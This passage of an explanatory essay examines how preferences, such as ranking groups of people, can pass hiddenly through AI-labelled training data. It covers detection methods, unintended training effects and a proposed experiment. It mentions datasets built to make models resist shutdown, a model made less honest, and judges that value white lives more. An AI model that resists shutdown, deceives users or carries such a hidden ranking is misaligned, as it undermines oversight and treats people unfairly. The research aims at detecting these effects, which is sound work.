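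Even so, a developer can't rule out a transmitted preference by reading AI-labelled data for biased statements, because there may be none to find. Ye and colleagues built 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary example answers but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, in a model trained on them. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 predicted a behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was correct in 86%. The datasets came from a search for surprising ones, so people would probably do better on ordinary data.

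Other checks work better than reading the data. Hu and colleagues search for a written instruction that makes a dataset as probable as possible under the starting model. The recovered instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 trials on number sequences, and the method also worked on selected preference pairs. It sometimes found the preference even in data that had not changed a student model. But it was less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by altering its internal activity instead of instructing it. A judge's ranking of nationalities would likewise come from training, not an instruction, so a failed search wouldn't show that the data is free of such a ranking. A more direct check would be to train a copy of the model on the data and measure its exchange rates before and after.

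### What would show that it happens by accident

Training has had unintended side effects in commercial models. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, made only after release, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, from GPT-5.1 on, increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that a reward for the "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

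The goblin case is a good precedent for a small, unplanned incentive that grows and spreads. It isn't an example of hidden transmission, since anyone could have searched the answers for the word "goblin". Neither case concerned human groups.

The closest test with human annotators is *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, a student project that used DPO to train separate versions of a very small Qwen model on neutral conversations rated by people in the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. It then compared each version's answers to opinion surveys with those of the four populations. No version matched its own annotators' country reliably better than the others. The American and British versions appeared to have a slight advantage, but every version matched American and British opinion best, so this would have happened regardless of who rated the conversations. With about 600 pairs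 per country, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

A convincing demonstration would need a judge that ranks groups without being instructed to. Phan, Kim and colleagues studied two models that would make a suitable pair of judges. The original Qwen3-14B ranked white people first, while their even-handed version came much closer to equality. Researchers could have both models judge the same pairs of answers about cooking or mathematics that mention no people, then train fresh copies of the Qwen3-14B base model on each set of verdicts. They would repeat the training several times, also train copies on shuffled verdicts to measure the effect of chance, and calculate each trained copy's exchange rates.

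If the original judge's students consistently valued white lives more than the other judge's students did, a ranking would have passed through data that doesn't mention race. Training a Llama model on the same verdicts would help to show how the ranking passed. If only the Qwen students changed, the shared starting model would be the likely reason. If Llama changed as much, the preferred answers probably contain a pattern that other models can learn too. To show that a commercial assistant had acquired a ranking this way, its developer would have to retrain it without the AI verdicts on such unrelated answers and find that the ranking shrank.
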